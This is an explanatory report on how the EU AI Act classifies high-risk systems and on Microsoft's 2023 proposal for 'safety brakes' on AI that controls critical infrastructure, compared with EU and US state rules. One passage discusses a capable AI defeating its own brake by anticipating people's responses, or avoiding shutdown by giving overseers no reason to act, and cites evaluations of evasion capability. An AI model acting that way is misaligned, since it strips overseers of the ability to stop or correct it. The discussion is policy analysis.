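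3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is a program that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that an official needs in order to decide on a benefit claim.

Article 6(3) begins with a general statement that a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The European Commission reads the four conditions as the only ways to qualify for this exemption, so a developer can't qualify by separately proving that its product is safe. In its view, regulators should also interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

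A CV-ranking tool stays in the high-risk tier even if its developer has tested it on thousands of applications and found no sign of bias. Rival products that nobody has tested are in the same tier. A regulator could accept the test results as grounds for a lower tier only after examining the tests, which is much of the work that the high-risk duties are meant to ensure. Staying in the tier adds to the careful developer's costs and can seem unfair, but that developer should find the duties easier to meet.

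The condition about patterns in past decisions is unusual because it takes human review into account, which normally can't lower a system's tier by itself. A program that compares finished decisions with earlier ones may lead an official to change a decision if the official reviews the case properly. The Commission interprets a proper review as a meaningful and comprehensive one that considers the original evidence as well as the program's output. The program may point out a discrepancy and give information about it, but it may not propose a new decision.

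A system that profiles people can't qualify for an exception under any of the four conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour is. The rule also covers profiling of people other than those the decision is about. A program that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its usual pattern could qualify for an exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

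Many of the uses in Annex III consist of judging people, so the profiling rule keeps most of the tools used to judge them in the high-risk tier. The exceptions mainly help the makers of tools for related clerical work.

### Two tools for handling CVs

Suppose a company sells two tools to recruiters. One compares CVs with a job description, scores the applicants and lists the best five. The other converts CVs from different file formats into a single layout and sorts degrees into standard categories.

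The company first has to determine whether the tools are AI. The ranking tool is, because it learned from past hiring decisions. The reformatting tool is AI if it uses a language model to find the relevant facts in each CV, but might not be if it only follows fixed rules for converting files. This example assumes that it uses a language model. Neither tool is high-risk under the product route, because the laws in Annex I don't regulate recruitment software.

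Under the listed-use route, both tools fall within the employment area, which includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The company therefore checks the exceptions, and the ranking tool meets none of them. Scoring applicants is part of the assessment itself, so it is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task, and no human has yet made an assessment that the tool could improve or compare with earlier ones. The European Commission requires only that a tool appreciably influence the decision, so a recruiter's freedom to ignore the list does not by itself exempt the tool. The ranking tool also profiles applicants, because it uses their personal data to estimate how well they would do the job, and this would keep it in the high-risk tier even if it met one of the exceptions.

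The reformatting tool does qualify. The Commission gives converting file formats and classifying degrees as examples of preparatory work, as long as the tool doesn't assign weight to what it finds. The tool handles personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't profiling. The company can sell it without meeting the high-risk duties, but the company must document its reasoning and register the tool.

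The reformatting tool could easily lose its exemption. If the company added a label that marked some CVs as more useful than others, the label would be a value judgement and the tool would become high-risk. The tool would also become high-risk if the company combined both tools in one product that reformats the CVs and then ranks them, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. The Commission would assess AI agents that pass work to one another in the same way. In its other recruitment examples, one feature can also determine whether a system is high-risk.

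| Tool | Result under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests changes to a candidate's CV and shows them only to the candidate | Not a listed use | The candidate controls it, outside the employer's selection process |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It confirms a single fact |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | The recruiter has already made the important choices |
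| Decides which qualifications the job needs, then writes the description | High-risk | It can affect who is able to get the job |
| Searches websites for people who meet a recruiter's criteria and draws up a shortlist | High-risk | It filters the candidates |

The shortlisting example is hard to reconcile with another example, in which the European Commission exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a searchable database. A recruiter who searches that database for people with a law degree and five years' experience also ends up with a shortlist. Perhaps the difference is that the database only returns the records that fit the search, while the shortlisting tool assesses which people are a good match. That distinction would be difficult to apply to a search engine that ranks results by relevance.

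The exempt tool could also keep someone from getting a job. If it misreads a foreign degree and records that the applicant has none, a recruiter may reject the applicant without opening the original CV. The product route has a failure test to catch systems that are harmless until they go wrong, but the listed-use route has no equivalent. Under the Act's preamble, preparatory work should have very little possible impact on the later assessment, but in its examples the Commission assumes that the tool works properly.

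### Intended purpose

The listed-use route depends almost entirely on the intended purpose that the developer states in its materials. That purpose is easy to identify when a product does only one thing, but harder for an ordinary chatbot, which can rank CVs, mark essays and assess benefit claims even though its developer may not have mentioned any of these uses.

The European Commission covers such products in the general part of its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. Unless the developer's materials consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will consider those uses when classifying the system, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A chatbot sold for "any office task" would therefore probably be high-risk, because ranking CVs is an office task that chatbots can do.

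A developer might try to keep its chatbot out of the high-risk tier by forbidding customers, in its terms of service, to use it for hiring. The Commission considers this insufficient if the developer's examples or general presentation of the product promote the forbidden use. For example, the company's website might have a video of a manager asking the chatbot to pick the best five of fifty CVs. A customer is far more likely to watch the video than to read the terms. The Act's definition of intended purpose also includes sales material as well as instructions, so a sentence in one document doesn't cancel what the developer says in another. And if a disclaimer were enough, every developer could leave the high-risk tier by adding one, while continuing to sell to the same customers.

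The developer must instead describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes that classification depends on substance rather than presentation, and it advises developers to check even the examples they publish for programmers. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because if a developer rules out hiring in every document and never promotes it, hiring is outside the intended purpose, even if the developer could foresee that some customers will use the system for it anyway. The Act calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse and defines it as use outside the intended purpose. The draft therefore stops developers from contradicting themselves, but it doesn't make classification depend on everything their customers do.

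When a customer becomes the legal developer by turning such a chatbot into a CV-ranking tool, the original developer must normally help by supplying technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. Under the European Union's July amendment, it doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion thus benefits the original developer twice, but leaves the customer responsible for a system that it didn't build and may not be able to examine properly.

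Developers could challenge the Commission's approach to general-purpose products. The Act refers to the use that the developer has specified, and a developer that says nothing about hiring has arguably not specified it. But a company that advertises a product for every purpose has in a sense specified them all. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still start from the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them would be wise to write down its reasons.

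The Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline, published the draft in May, and later extended the public consultation to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The final text will have to reflect the July amendment, which became law after the draft came out.

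### Duties and dates

The developer of a high-risk system must provide for risk assessment, data checks, logs, documentation and human oversight. It must also make the system accurate and secure, run a quality management system, and monitor how the product performs after sale. Before the sale, the developer carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, so the developer of a CV-ranking tool does the assessment itself. Deployers also have duties, and some must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

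None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them because the standards weren't ready and many national authorities weren't in place.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission originally proposed linking the dates to the availability of standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as Paul, Weiss notes, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

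Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold. A company that sells the first copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For other systems, the exemption gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the product fairer or more accurate.

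## What did Microsoft propose for AI that controls critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and transport whose failure would endanger people or disrupt society. It is one of the eight areas in the EU's list of high-risk uses. While the EU was still negotiating that list, Microsoft set out its own view of which infrastructure AI needs special rules in *Governing AI*, a paper released on 25 May 2023. The paper makes five recommendations to governments, the second of which is to require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure. A safety brake is a built-in means of detecting unintended behaviour and disengaging the system or shutting it down.

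Microsoft wanted governments to require the equivalent of a lift's safety brake for AI that runs electricity grids, water systems, emergency responses and city traffic. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable that held up his lift, and a brake caught the car. Cities later required such brakes in their building codes.

### The four criteria

Much of the AI at a power or water company doesn't control anything dangerous. Microsoft gave employee productivity tools and customer service agents as examples of low-risk systems that don't need the same safeguards. A chatbot that explains water bills works in a critical sector, but it can't open a valve. To pick out the systems that do need brakes, Microsoft suggested starting with those that:

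- make decisions or act in ways that affect large networks
- handle or control physical inputs and outputs
- work "autonomously or semi-autonomously"
- carry a "significant potential risk" of doing physical, economic or environmental harm on a large scale

Microsoft offered this list to start a discussion, and it didn't explain whether a system must meet all four criteria. It probably must. If one were enough, the customer service chatbot would need a safety brake because it answers people on its own, yet Microsoft had just excluded it. The test is therefore:

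Safety brake required = controls critical infrastructure AND networked AND physical AND at least semi-autonomous AND significant risk of large-scale harm

On this reading, the test may miss systems that Microsoft seemed to want to cover. For example, a city might use AI to decide which ambulance answers each call. The software receives calls and sends messages, which may not count as physical inputs and outputs, but a fault could delay every ambulance in the city. Software that approves bank payments could cause economic harm, which Microsoft also counts, but it has no obvious physical inputs. A regulator could drop the physical criterion and rely on the one about large-scale harm, though the test would then depend more on the vaguest of the four criteria.

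When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September, he reworded the criteria. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) suggested that regulators focus at first on "highly capable AI systems" that meet the four criteria. Microsoft's paper uses "highly capable" for only the few most advanced models, but the danger depends more on what a system controls than on how advanced it is. If a regulator used the paper's definition, a simple neural network that controls a dam's gates would not need a brake, even if many people lived downstream.

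Smith also changed the last criterion to the harm a system could cause if it failed. That wording arguably leaves out a system that works perfectly but is under an attacker's control. In 2009, the North American grid's security chief warned utilities not to make the same omission when listing their critical equipment.

The hardest system to classify is one that only gives advice. For example, an AI might recommend which power lines to switch on and off, with a human controller approving each change. Microsoft didn't define "semi-autonomously", so the developer could argue that the system falls outside the class because the controller makes all the decisions. But if the controller approves all 200 recommendations in a shift, the grid ends up in the same state as if the AI had acted alone. By the same argument, a developer could take a fully autonomous product out of the class by adding an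 approval button.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the controller has stopped checking, because the recommendations may all be good. Planting known errors among them would give better evidence, as it would with recruiters. Legislators could also word the criterion differently. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), part of a state law on infrastructure AI, covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in making a consequential decision. That seems to include the grid adviser, but the law doesn't define a consequential decision. It also exempts technology that makes recommendations in natural language and is subject to a policy against generating unlawful content, so a chatbot that gave the controller the same advice in sentences might not be covered.

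### The four steps

Microsoft proposed that governments act in four steps:

1. The government defines the class of high-risk systems that need safety brakes.
2. Developers build the brakes into those systems.
3. Operators, such as utilities, test and monitor the systems to make sure that people stay in control.
4. The systems run only in licensed AI data centres, where the data centre's operator can also intervene.

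The first step leaves most of the classification to the government. Microsoft noted that the US Secretary of Homeland Security already works with other agencies to identify critical infrastructure, and that one agency lists 16 critical sectors. But a list of sectors doesn't determine which AI systems within them pose a "significant potential risk". Microsoft set no cutoff for the probability of harm or the number of people affected, and it didn't say who would apply the definition to a particular product. A regulator could add numerical cutoffs, like the 1,500 megawatts in the grid's security rules. Otherwise, it would have to rely on somebody's judgement.

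As in chemical plants, the operator is often best placed to judge whether a system is high-risk, because the same pump controller could serve a village or a city of three million. But Microsoft's proposal requires the developer to design the safety brake into the product, perhaps before it has a customer. The design may be finished by the time a large utility decides that the system is high-risk. Developers could avoid this problem by putting a brake in every copy, or by selling a version without one under a contract that limits it to small sites.

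Microsoft also set out no procedure for disputes, either for developers who disagreed with the regulator or for residents who thought a system at their local waterworks belonged in the class. Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft supports a public registry of high-risk AI systems, which would help people find out where such systems are in use. But a system that its developer had wrongly left out of the class presumably wouldn't appear there.

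The paper is inconsistent about who should build the safety brake. Smith's foreword gives the job to operators, while the main text gives it to developers. His Senate testimony also gives it to developers, and adds that deployers must prove they can operate the brake. Giving the job to developers is more practical, since a water company that buys a finished product usually can't redesign it.

### What a brake would have to do

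Microsoft wanted operators to be able to prove that people can remain in control at all times. Stopping a lift makes it safe, but a power grid has to match supply to demand every second, so switching off its AI helps only if a person or another system can take over immediately. To prove that people can stay in control, a utility would have to test the whole handover, not just the switch. Controllers who have left a task to AI for years may be out of practice, and 737 MAX pilots didn't respond to a sudden failure as Boeing had assumed.

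The brake must also detect when it is needed. A falling lift is easy to detect, but an AI system's mistake can look like a sensible decision. If the system lowers a reservoir's water level before a storm, an automatic check can't easily determine whether the system predicted the storm correctly or misread the forecast. A check that stopped every unusual action would interrupt the system often, and operators might start to ignore the check or turn it off.

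Licensed data centres are meant to provide a second brake in case the first one fails. To get a licence, the data centre's operator would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly on export controls. How much the second brake adds depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose each brake fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together only one time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both brakes, the result is:

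P(both fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about one time in 900, so the shared causes make a double failure roughly eleven times as likely. One shared cause could be that nobody notices the problem. Data centre staff can see what their computers are doing but not what the pumps are doing, so they may need the utility to tell them when to intervene. Microsoft expected utilities, data centre operators and regulators to coordinate closely, but if data centre staff wait for the utility to call before using the second brake, it depends on the same people as the first.

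### Objections and Microsoft's answers

Microsoft sells cloud computing, so a rule that AI for infrastructure must run in licensed data centres could bring it customers. Microsoft answered that the licence holder needn't be a large cloud company, because infrastructure operators could build their own facilities and qualify. The rule wouldn't formally exclude anyone, but a small water company could hardly afford to build and secure a licensed facility and would probably rent space from a company that already had one.

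Critics made a similar objection to Microsoft's broader plan to license the most advanced AI models. GeekWire, a technology news site, pointed out in May 2023 that licensing could protect established companies from competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance, and few other companies could match that. Asked about this in September, Smith agreed that the problem was critical. In GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he said that a system open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards" and that only the more powerful and risky applications should need a licence. He didn't say how to keep the cost down for the companies that did need one.

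Microsoft itself raised another objection, that a more capable AI system might defeat its own brake by predicting how people would respond and working around them. It replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, had tested GPT-4 and Claude and concluded that neither was capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Those tests don't cover current models, and *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* (Endicott, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Smith was warning that AI was slipping beyond human control.

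Even in 2023, the tests answered only part of the objection. They showed that the models of the time couldn't evade control, but they didn't show that a brake would stop a model that could. Engineers can make a brake harder to defeat by using a physical switch or a data centre control that the AI can't access. Microsoft's second brake would help with this. But a capable system could still avoid being stopped by giving the people in charge no reason to use the brake.

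Governments could also leave the job to the regulators that already oversee each industry. Google recommended this approach for AI in general in May 2023 and wanted those regulators to report gaps in the law, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Microsoft agreed for applications but wanted a new agency for the most advanced models. An energy regulator knows better than a new AI agency would what happens when a substation fails, but it is less likely to notice that the power company, the waterworks and the ambulance service all depend on the same model.

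### Later versions

Microsoft adapted the paper for other countries during 2023 but barely changed the section on safety brakes. *Governing AI* for India has the same four criteria and four steps. It leaves out the passage about Homeland Security and the 16 sectors, and its safety-brake section names no Indian authority that could define the class instead. *Governing AI* for Japan also keeps the criteria and steps. In a different section, it mentions a 2022 economic security law that covers 14 infrastructure sectors and may require the government to screen AI tools critical to them. Japan could have used that law as a starting point for defining the class, but the paper doesn't connect the law to safety brakes.

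Microsoft wanted action in Europe before the AI Act took effect. In June 2023, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith proposed that the G7 group of rich democracies include safety brakes in a voluntary code, which countries would then write into their own rules. He also suggested that high-risk systems might need new international agencies modelled on the one for civil aviation.

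By 2026 Microsoft's public statements were mostly about advanced AI in general. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, reported that Smith thought the government was right to act but complained that it had only one tool. A British lawmaker said hospitals had lost access to crucial technology overnight. The safety brakes Microsoft proposed in 2023 would have had a narrower effect, because a utility could disconnect one faulty system while everyone else kept access to the underlying model.

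In October 2026 Smith called for global AI rules that would include incident reports and an emergency brake for developers (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). In an essay published on 8 December, he called for "legal limits" on AI's most dangerous capabilities (Associated Press, 2026, *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails*). Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would restrict the release of such capabilities (Goldman, 2026, *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*). These restrictions would depend on what the AI can do, whereas the safety brake proposed in 2023 depended mainly on what the AI controlled. Endicott repeated the earlier objection about competition, describing the new proposals as "pulling up the ladder" on smaller rivals.

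### Did any government adopt the idea?

No government appears to have enacted Microsoft's four steps. In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley adopted the term "safety brakes" but gave it a different meaning. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* applied it to telling people when AI is making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review. Those measures would help someone denied a bank loan, but they wouldn't stop a malfunctioning pump. In September 2025, the two senators introduced a bill that would keep advanced AI models off the market until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

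As first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) came closer to Microsoft's proposal. It required deployers to be able to disable an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause, and run a yearly test of a plan for operating the facility without the AI. In some ways the bill was better than Microsoft's version, because it dealt with what happens after someone shuts the AI down.

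The Montana Legislature removed all of these duties before passing the bill. The final text, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), only requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The deployer can write the policy after putting the system into use, so an AI system could be running a power station before anyone has planned how to shut it down. The Ohio General Assembly's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would also require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure.

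California state senator Jerry McNerney has proposed stricter rules for power and gas utilities. His bill, SB 1011, would require them to test AI before using it and to involve people in high-risk decisions, according to E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. His earlier bill on AI in critical infrastructure stalled in the state Assembly. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists ways to slow, suspend or shut down AI, including moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system. The bill also refers to the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

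## Which AI systems that run infrastructure does the law actually cover?

Microsoft wanted safety brakes on AI that controls power grids, water systems and city traffic. The EU has a high-risk category for critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's current reading, however, that category may leave out AI that runs a power grid while covering AI that controls the fire alarm in a data centre. Montana's law on infrastructure AI focuses more directly on control, but it requires little more than a written policy.

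### The three conditions in EU law

Annex III of the AI Act lists AI that developers intend as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this comes down to three conditions:

High-risk = direct safety function AND listed sector AND designated operator

The exceptions for minor tasks still apply in principle but will rarely exempt infrastructure systems. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reasons in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the narrow, supportive work the exceptions are for.

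The listed sectors are road traffic, water (including sewage treatment), gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud computing and internet exchange points. Railways and aviation are not on the list, although AI in trains and aircraft can be high-risk under the product route. The Commission also leaves out oil, hydrogen and the specifically nuclear parts of a nuclear power station, which other EU laws govern. Annex III lists emergency dispatch separately, so the EU covers the ambulance software that Microsoft's criteria might miss.

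The third condition comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which each member state identifies the operators it considers critical. This partly solves a problem that Microsoft left open, which is that the same pump controller can serve a village or a large city. The controller can be high-risk only at water companies that the government has identified as critical.

But the developer has to classify the controller before selling it, and it may not know which of its customers are on the government's list, because operators don't have to tell their suppliers. The Commission says that a developer can meet the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is, or that an operator can require compliance in the contract without explaining why. If neither does, a developer could in good faith sell a system classified in the lower tier to an operator on the list.

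The draft is also inconsistent about this condition. In one paragraph, a system is high-risk only if a designated operator uses it. In others, the developer only has to intend it for such an operator. Under the second version, a developer that markets its controller to every water company in Europe presumably intends it for the designated ones too, and would have to treat every copy as high-risk unless it clearly excluded those companies.

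### What counts as a safety function

The Commission lists six safety functions, and a system needs only one of them:

1. It detects situations that could directly cause physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in a plant.
2. It detects a need for maintenance or inspection that would directly endanger the infrastructure and people if nobody carried it out.
3. It prevents harm, for example by stopping equipment from starting when something is wrong.
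4. It controls or limits harm by adjusting how the infrastructure operates.
5. It reduces the consequences of a dangerous situation, for example by triggering a safe stop.
6. It controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

The system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. AI that only informs, supports, organises or optimises doesn't count, so a program that lowers a utility's fuel costs is normally outside the category. AI that guards only against non-physical harm, such as a violation of someone's rights, is outside it too.

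The Commission also excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity, following the Act's preamble. One of its examples is a program that monitors a power grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. Legislators may have wanted to avoid slowing down defenders, who must update their tools whenever attackers change their methods. But an intrusion can stop infrastructure without touching any safety equipment. When hackers locked the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, queues formed at petrol stations and prices jumped, according to the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an analysis of American infrastructure policy.

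The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether another system could prevent the harm, and this seems to decide several of its examples. The list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts, but an AI tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, because the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it. A similar tool for roads is not high-risk either, because it is only one of several precautions.

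Giving credit for a backup makes sense if the backup is independent, as with the relief valve that lowered the required level of a reactor's shutdown system. But in industrial control, engineers estimate how often a backup fails before they give credit for it. The Commission doesn't require an estimate, so a developer could claim credit for a backup that is old, poorly maintained or vulnerable to the same fault.

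Some of the other examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission excludes robots that patrol heating plants because they can only detect problems, although detection is the first function on its list. It includes cameras and radar that protect an electricity site's perimeter, which also mostly detect things. The cameras exist largely to stop intruders, yet the draft excludes components that guard solely against damage by third parties. A live translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because it helps drivers and control centres understand each other. That may well prevent accidents, but it's difficult to see how translation directly protects the physical integrity of a road.

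### Why running the grid may not count

*Recital 55*, a passage of the preamble on DATUREX's site, explains that the category exists because failures could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure directly but are not necessary for it to function. An AI system that runs a power grid may therefore fall outside the category, even though it seems an obvious candidate.

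A fire alarm controller fits that description, because the servers in a data centre can run without it. The Commission gives a similar reason for including AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges. It compares this AI to an emergency button, because operators don't need it to manage the bridge. AI that decides how much electricity each power station should produce doesn't fit, because the grid can't operate unless something makes those decisions. The more an operator depends on an AI system to run its infrastructure, the less the system resembles a safety component.

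Legislators seem to have wanted some separation of this kind. During the negotiations, Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* reported that members of the European Parliament were working on a proposal to distinguish management systems from safety components. The distinction has an engineering rationale. Power grids have protective equipment that disconnects a line when the current gets too high, whatever the control software is doing. If that equipment works, a software error needn't destroy anything, so regulators might reasonably concentrate on the equipment.

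Disconnecting a power line to protect it may not protect the people who depend on it, though. Ice storms in February 2021 caused a power crisis in Texas that killed 246 people by an official estimate, according to the Mercatus Center. Weather caused that crisis, but people would have been just as cold if faulty software had cut the power. What the law covers therefore depends heavily on whether loss of service counts as a harm, or only damage to the infrastructure and injuries that follow directly from that damage. The Commission takes the narrower view. It accepts that a traffic analysis tool may affect the availability of services but does not consider the tool responsible for harmful outcomes.

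### The definition and the 2026 amendment

The Commission's narrow reading is difficult to square with the definition in Article 3(14) of the Act, which has two halves:

Safety component = fulfils a safety function OR its failure endangers people or property

The second half can put a boiler's fuel-saving software in the high-risk tier. For infrastructure, though, the Commission recognises only the six safety functions, so a system does not qualify just because its failure would cause danger.

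The European Union changed only the first half of the definition in July 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which concern safety components. They contain the exclusion for non-safety uses such as performance optimisation, and the rule that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall" qualify anyway. The exclusion applies throughout the Act, so neither paragraph appears to be limited to products.

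Read literally, the amended law would treat AI that runs a power grid as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if the developer described the system as a way to save money. Recital 55 is part of the preamble, which in EU law helps to interpret the articles but can't override them, so a court might not let it exclude a system that the articles include.

The Commission could reply that the definition refers to a component of a product or of an AI system, and a power grid is neither. The definition would therefore need some adjustment before it could apply to infrastructure, and Recital 55 is the obvious place to look for one. This is a reasonable argument for consulting the recital, but a weaker one for dropping half the definition.

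Timing doesn't explain the mismatch either. The draft came out two months before the amendment became law, but the Commission stated in its consultation notice that the draft already took the changes to the definition into account. BSA, a software industry group, reproduces the notice in its response. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national regulators are likely to follow the guidelines, so a developer that relied on the narrow reading might go unchallenged for years.

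### Six systems compared

The table shows the differences by applying the EU draft and Microsoft's four criteria to six systems. It assumes that a designated operator uses each system and that a system must meet all four of Microsoft's criteria. The European Commission classified the first five systems, and its answers also appear on its *Critical Infrastructure* page. The Commission gives no example of autonomous grid dispatch, meaning AI that sets the output of power stations without waiting for approval, so the EU answer for that system is an inference, as are all the answers in the Microsoft column.

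| System | EU draft | Source of EU answer | Microsoft's criteria | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light control | High-risk | Commission | Covered | It changes signals across a city, and a fault could cause crashes |
| Data-centre fire alarm control | High-risk | Commission | Probably not covered | It protects people and equipment, but usually in one building |
| Grid anomaly detection | High-risk in one example, not in another | Commission | Probably not covered | It informs operators but doesn't control equipment |
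| Grid imbalance forecasting | Not high-risk | Commission | Probably not covered | Its errors affect the grid only through other decisions |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | Not high-risk | Commission | Probably not covered | It alerts staff but doesn't operate the grid |
| Autonomous grid dispatch | Unclear | Inferred | Covered | It runs the grid, and a fault could cut power to a large area |

The EU category depends mainly on what a system protects, while Microsoft's depends on what it controls. They disagree most clearly about the fire alarm controller, which protects a great deal but controls little, and grid dispatch, which controls a great deal but protects little.

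Small changes to a product could alter some of these answers. If the cybersecurity tool could disconnect a substation by itself, it would probably meet Microsoft's criteria, but the Commission would presumably still exclude it if it disconnected the substation only to keep intruders out.

The traffic-light example is the best reason to think the Commission might include grid dispatch. Cities use traffic lights to manage traffic as well as to keep it safe, and the Commission still calls AI that adjusts them a safety component. It excludes traffic analysis software that doesn't directly trigger changes. By analogy, the category would include AI that changes the output of power stations but not AI that only forecasts demand. Dispatch could also fit the fourth safety function if the developer intends it to keep the grid stable as well as cheap to run. However, the Commission excludes optimisation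 tools when separate systems handle the core safety functions, and most developers could describe dispatch that way.

### Two answers for detecting anomalies

The European Commission classifies AI that detects anomalies in a grid according to how it is used. It is high-risk when it looks for unusual patterns to support decisions about critical functions, such as stability or shutting down part of the grid. It isn't high-risk when its output is used, for example, as a basis for later improvements and a human operator checks the anomalies.

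Timing doesn't reconcile the two examples, even though a warning that informs a shutdown in the next five minutes matters more to safety than a report that engineers read next month. In a third example, AI predicts an imminent outage and warns the control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent it. That is plainly a live decision about the stability of the grid, but the Commission still says the system isn't high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself.

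Human review doesn't resolve the conflict either. Under the Commission's general rule, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls within a listed use, but in the grid examples the presence of an operator seems to matter. An operator is also present in the example the Commission calls high-risk, since the AI there only supports decisions.

In analyzing the outage warning, the Commission considers false alarms but not missed outages, which would leave people without power. It reasons that a false alarm doesn't create an outage, which is true, although it might prompt an unnecessary intervention. Yet the Commission relies on missed warnings in its analysis of the bridge system, because one could let the bridge collapse with people on it.

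Traders and grid operators act on imbalance forecasts, which predict the gap between electricity supply and demand, for example over the next 15 minutes. The Commission concedes that a bad forecast could mislead them, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply, but it places these systems outside the high-risk tier because their link to any harm is not "direct". A developer can use the same argument for almost any software whose output somebody else acts on.

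### What respondents wanted

In response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, Eurelectric (2025), which represents European power companies, asked for the high-risk tier to cover only AI that directly affects safety components, leaving out supportive algorithms. The 2026 draft largely grants this request. In response to that draft, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) asked for clearer definitions of safety functions, safety components and malfunctioning, which seems fair given the anomaly detection examples.

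Several other respondents proposed broadening the category to include systems that are integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the high-risk list. That wording would almost certainly cover grid dispatch. The Commission decided only to keep monitoring how operators use such systems and what harm they cause. It can still add a use to an existing area of Annex III without a new law, provided that the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

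The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of a safety component too narrow. They worry that it leaves out promising uses such as demand-side management, which adjusts when and how much electricity customers use. A single mistake in this software could switch many heaters or car chargers on or off at once. The AI Act has no liability rules, so if faulty AI damages the electricity network, the network's owner may have to rely on national liability law, which differs between member states.

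Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when failures would be small and frequent, but less so for a power grid, where the first serious failure could affect millions of people. The Commission could learn more from near misses and tests of backup systems than from a count of accidents.

### The United States

Montana's Right to Compute Act (SB 212, passed in 2025) applies when a critical AI system controls infrastructure wholly or partly. Autonomous grid dispatch therefore fits the Montana law more easily than the EU category, provided it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" under that law. But a Montana utility that uses AI to control a power station only has to write a risk management policy, whereas an EU developer of a high-risk fire alarm controller will have to test, document and assess it before sale.

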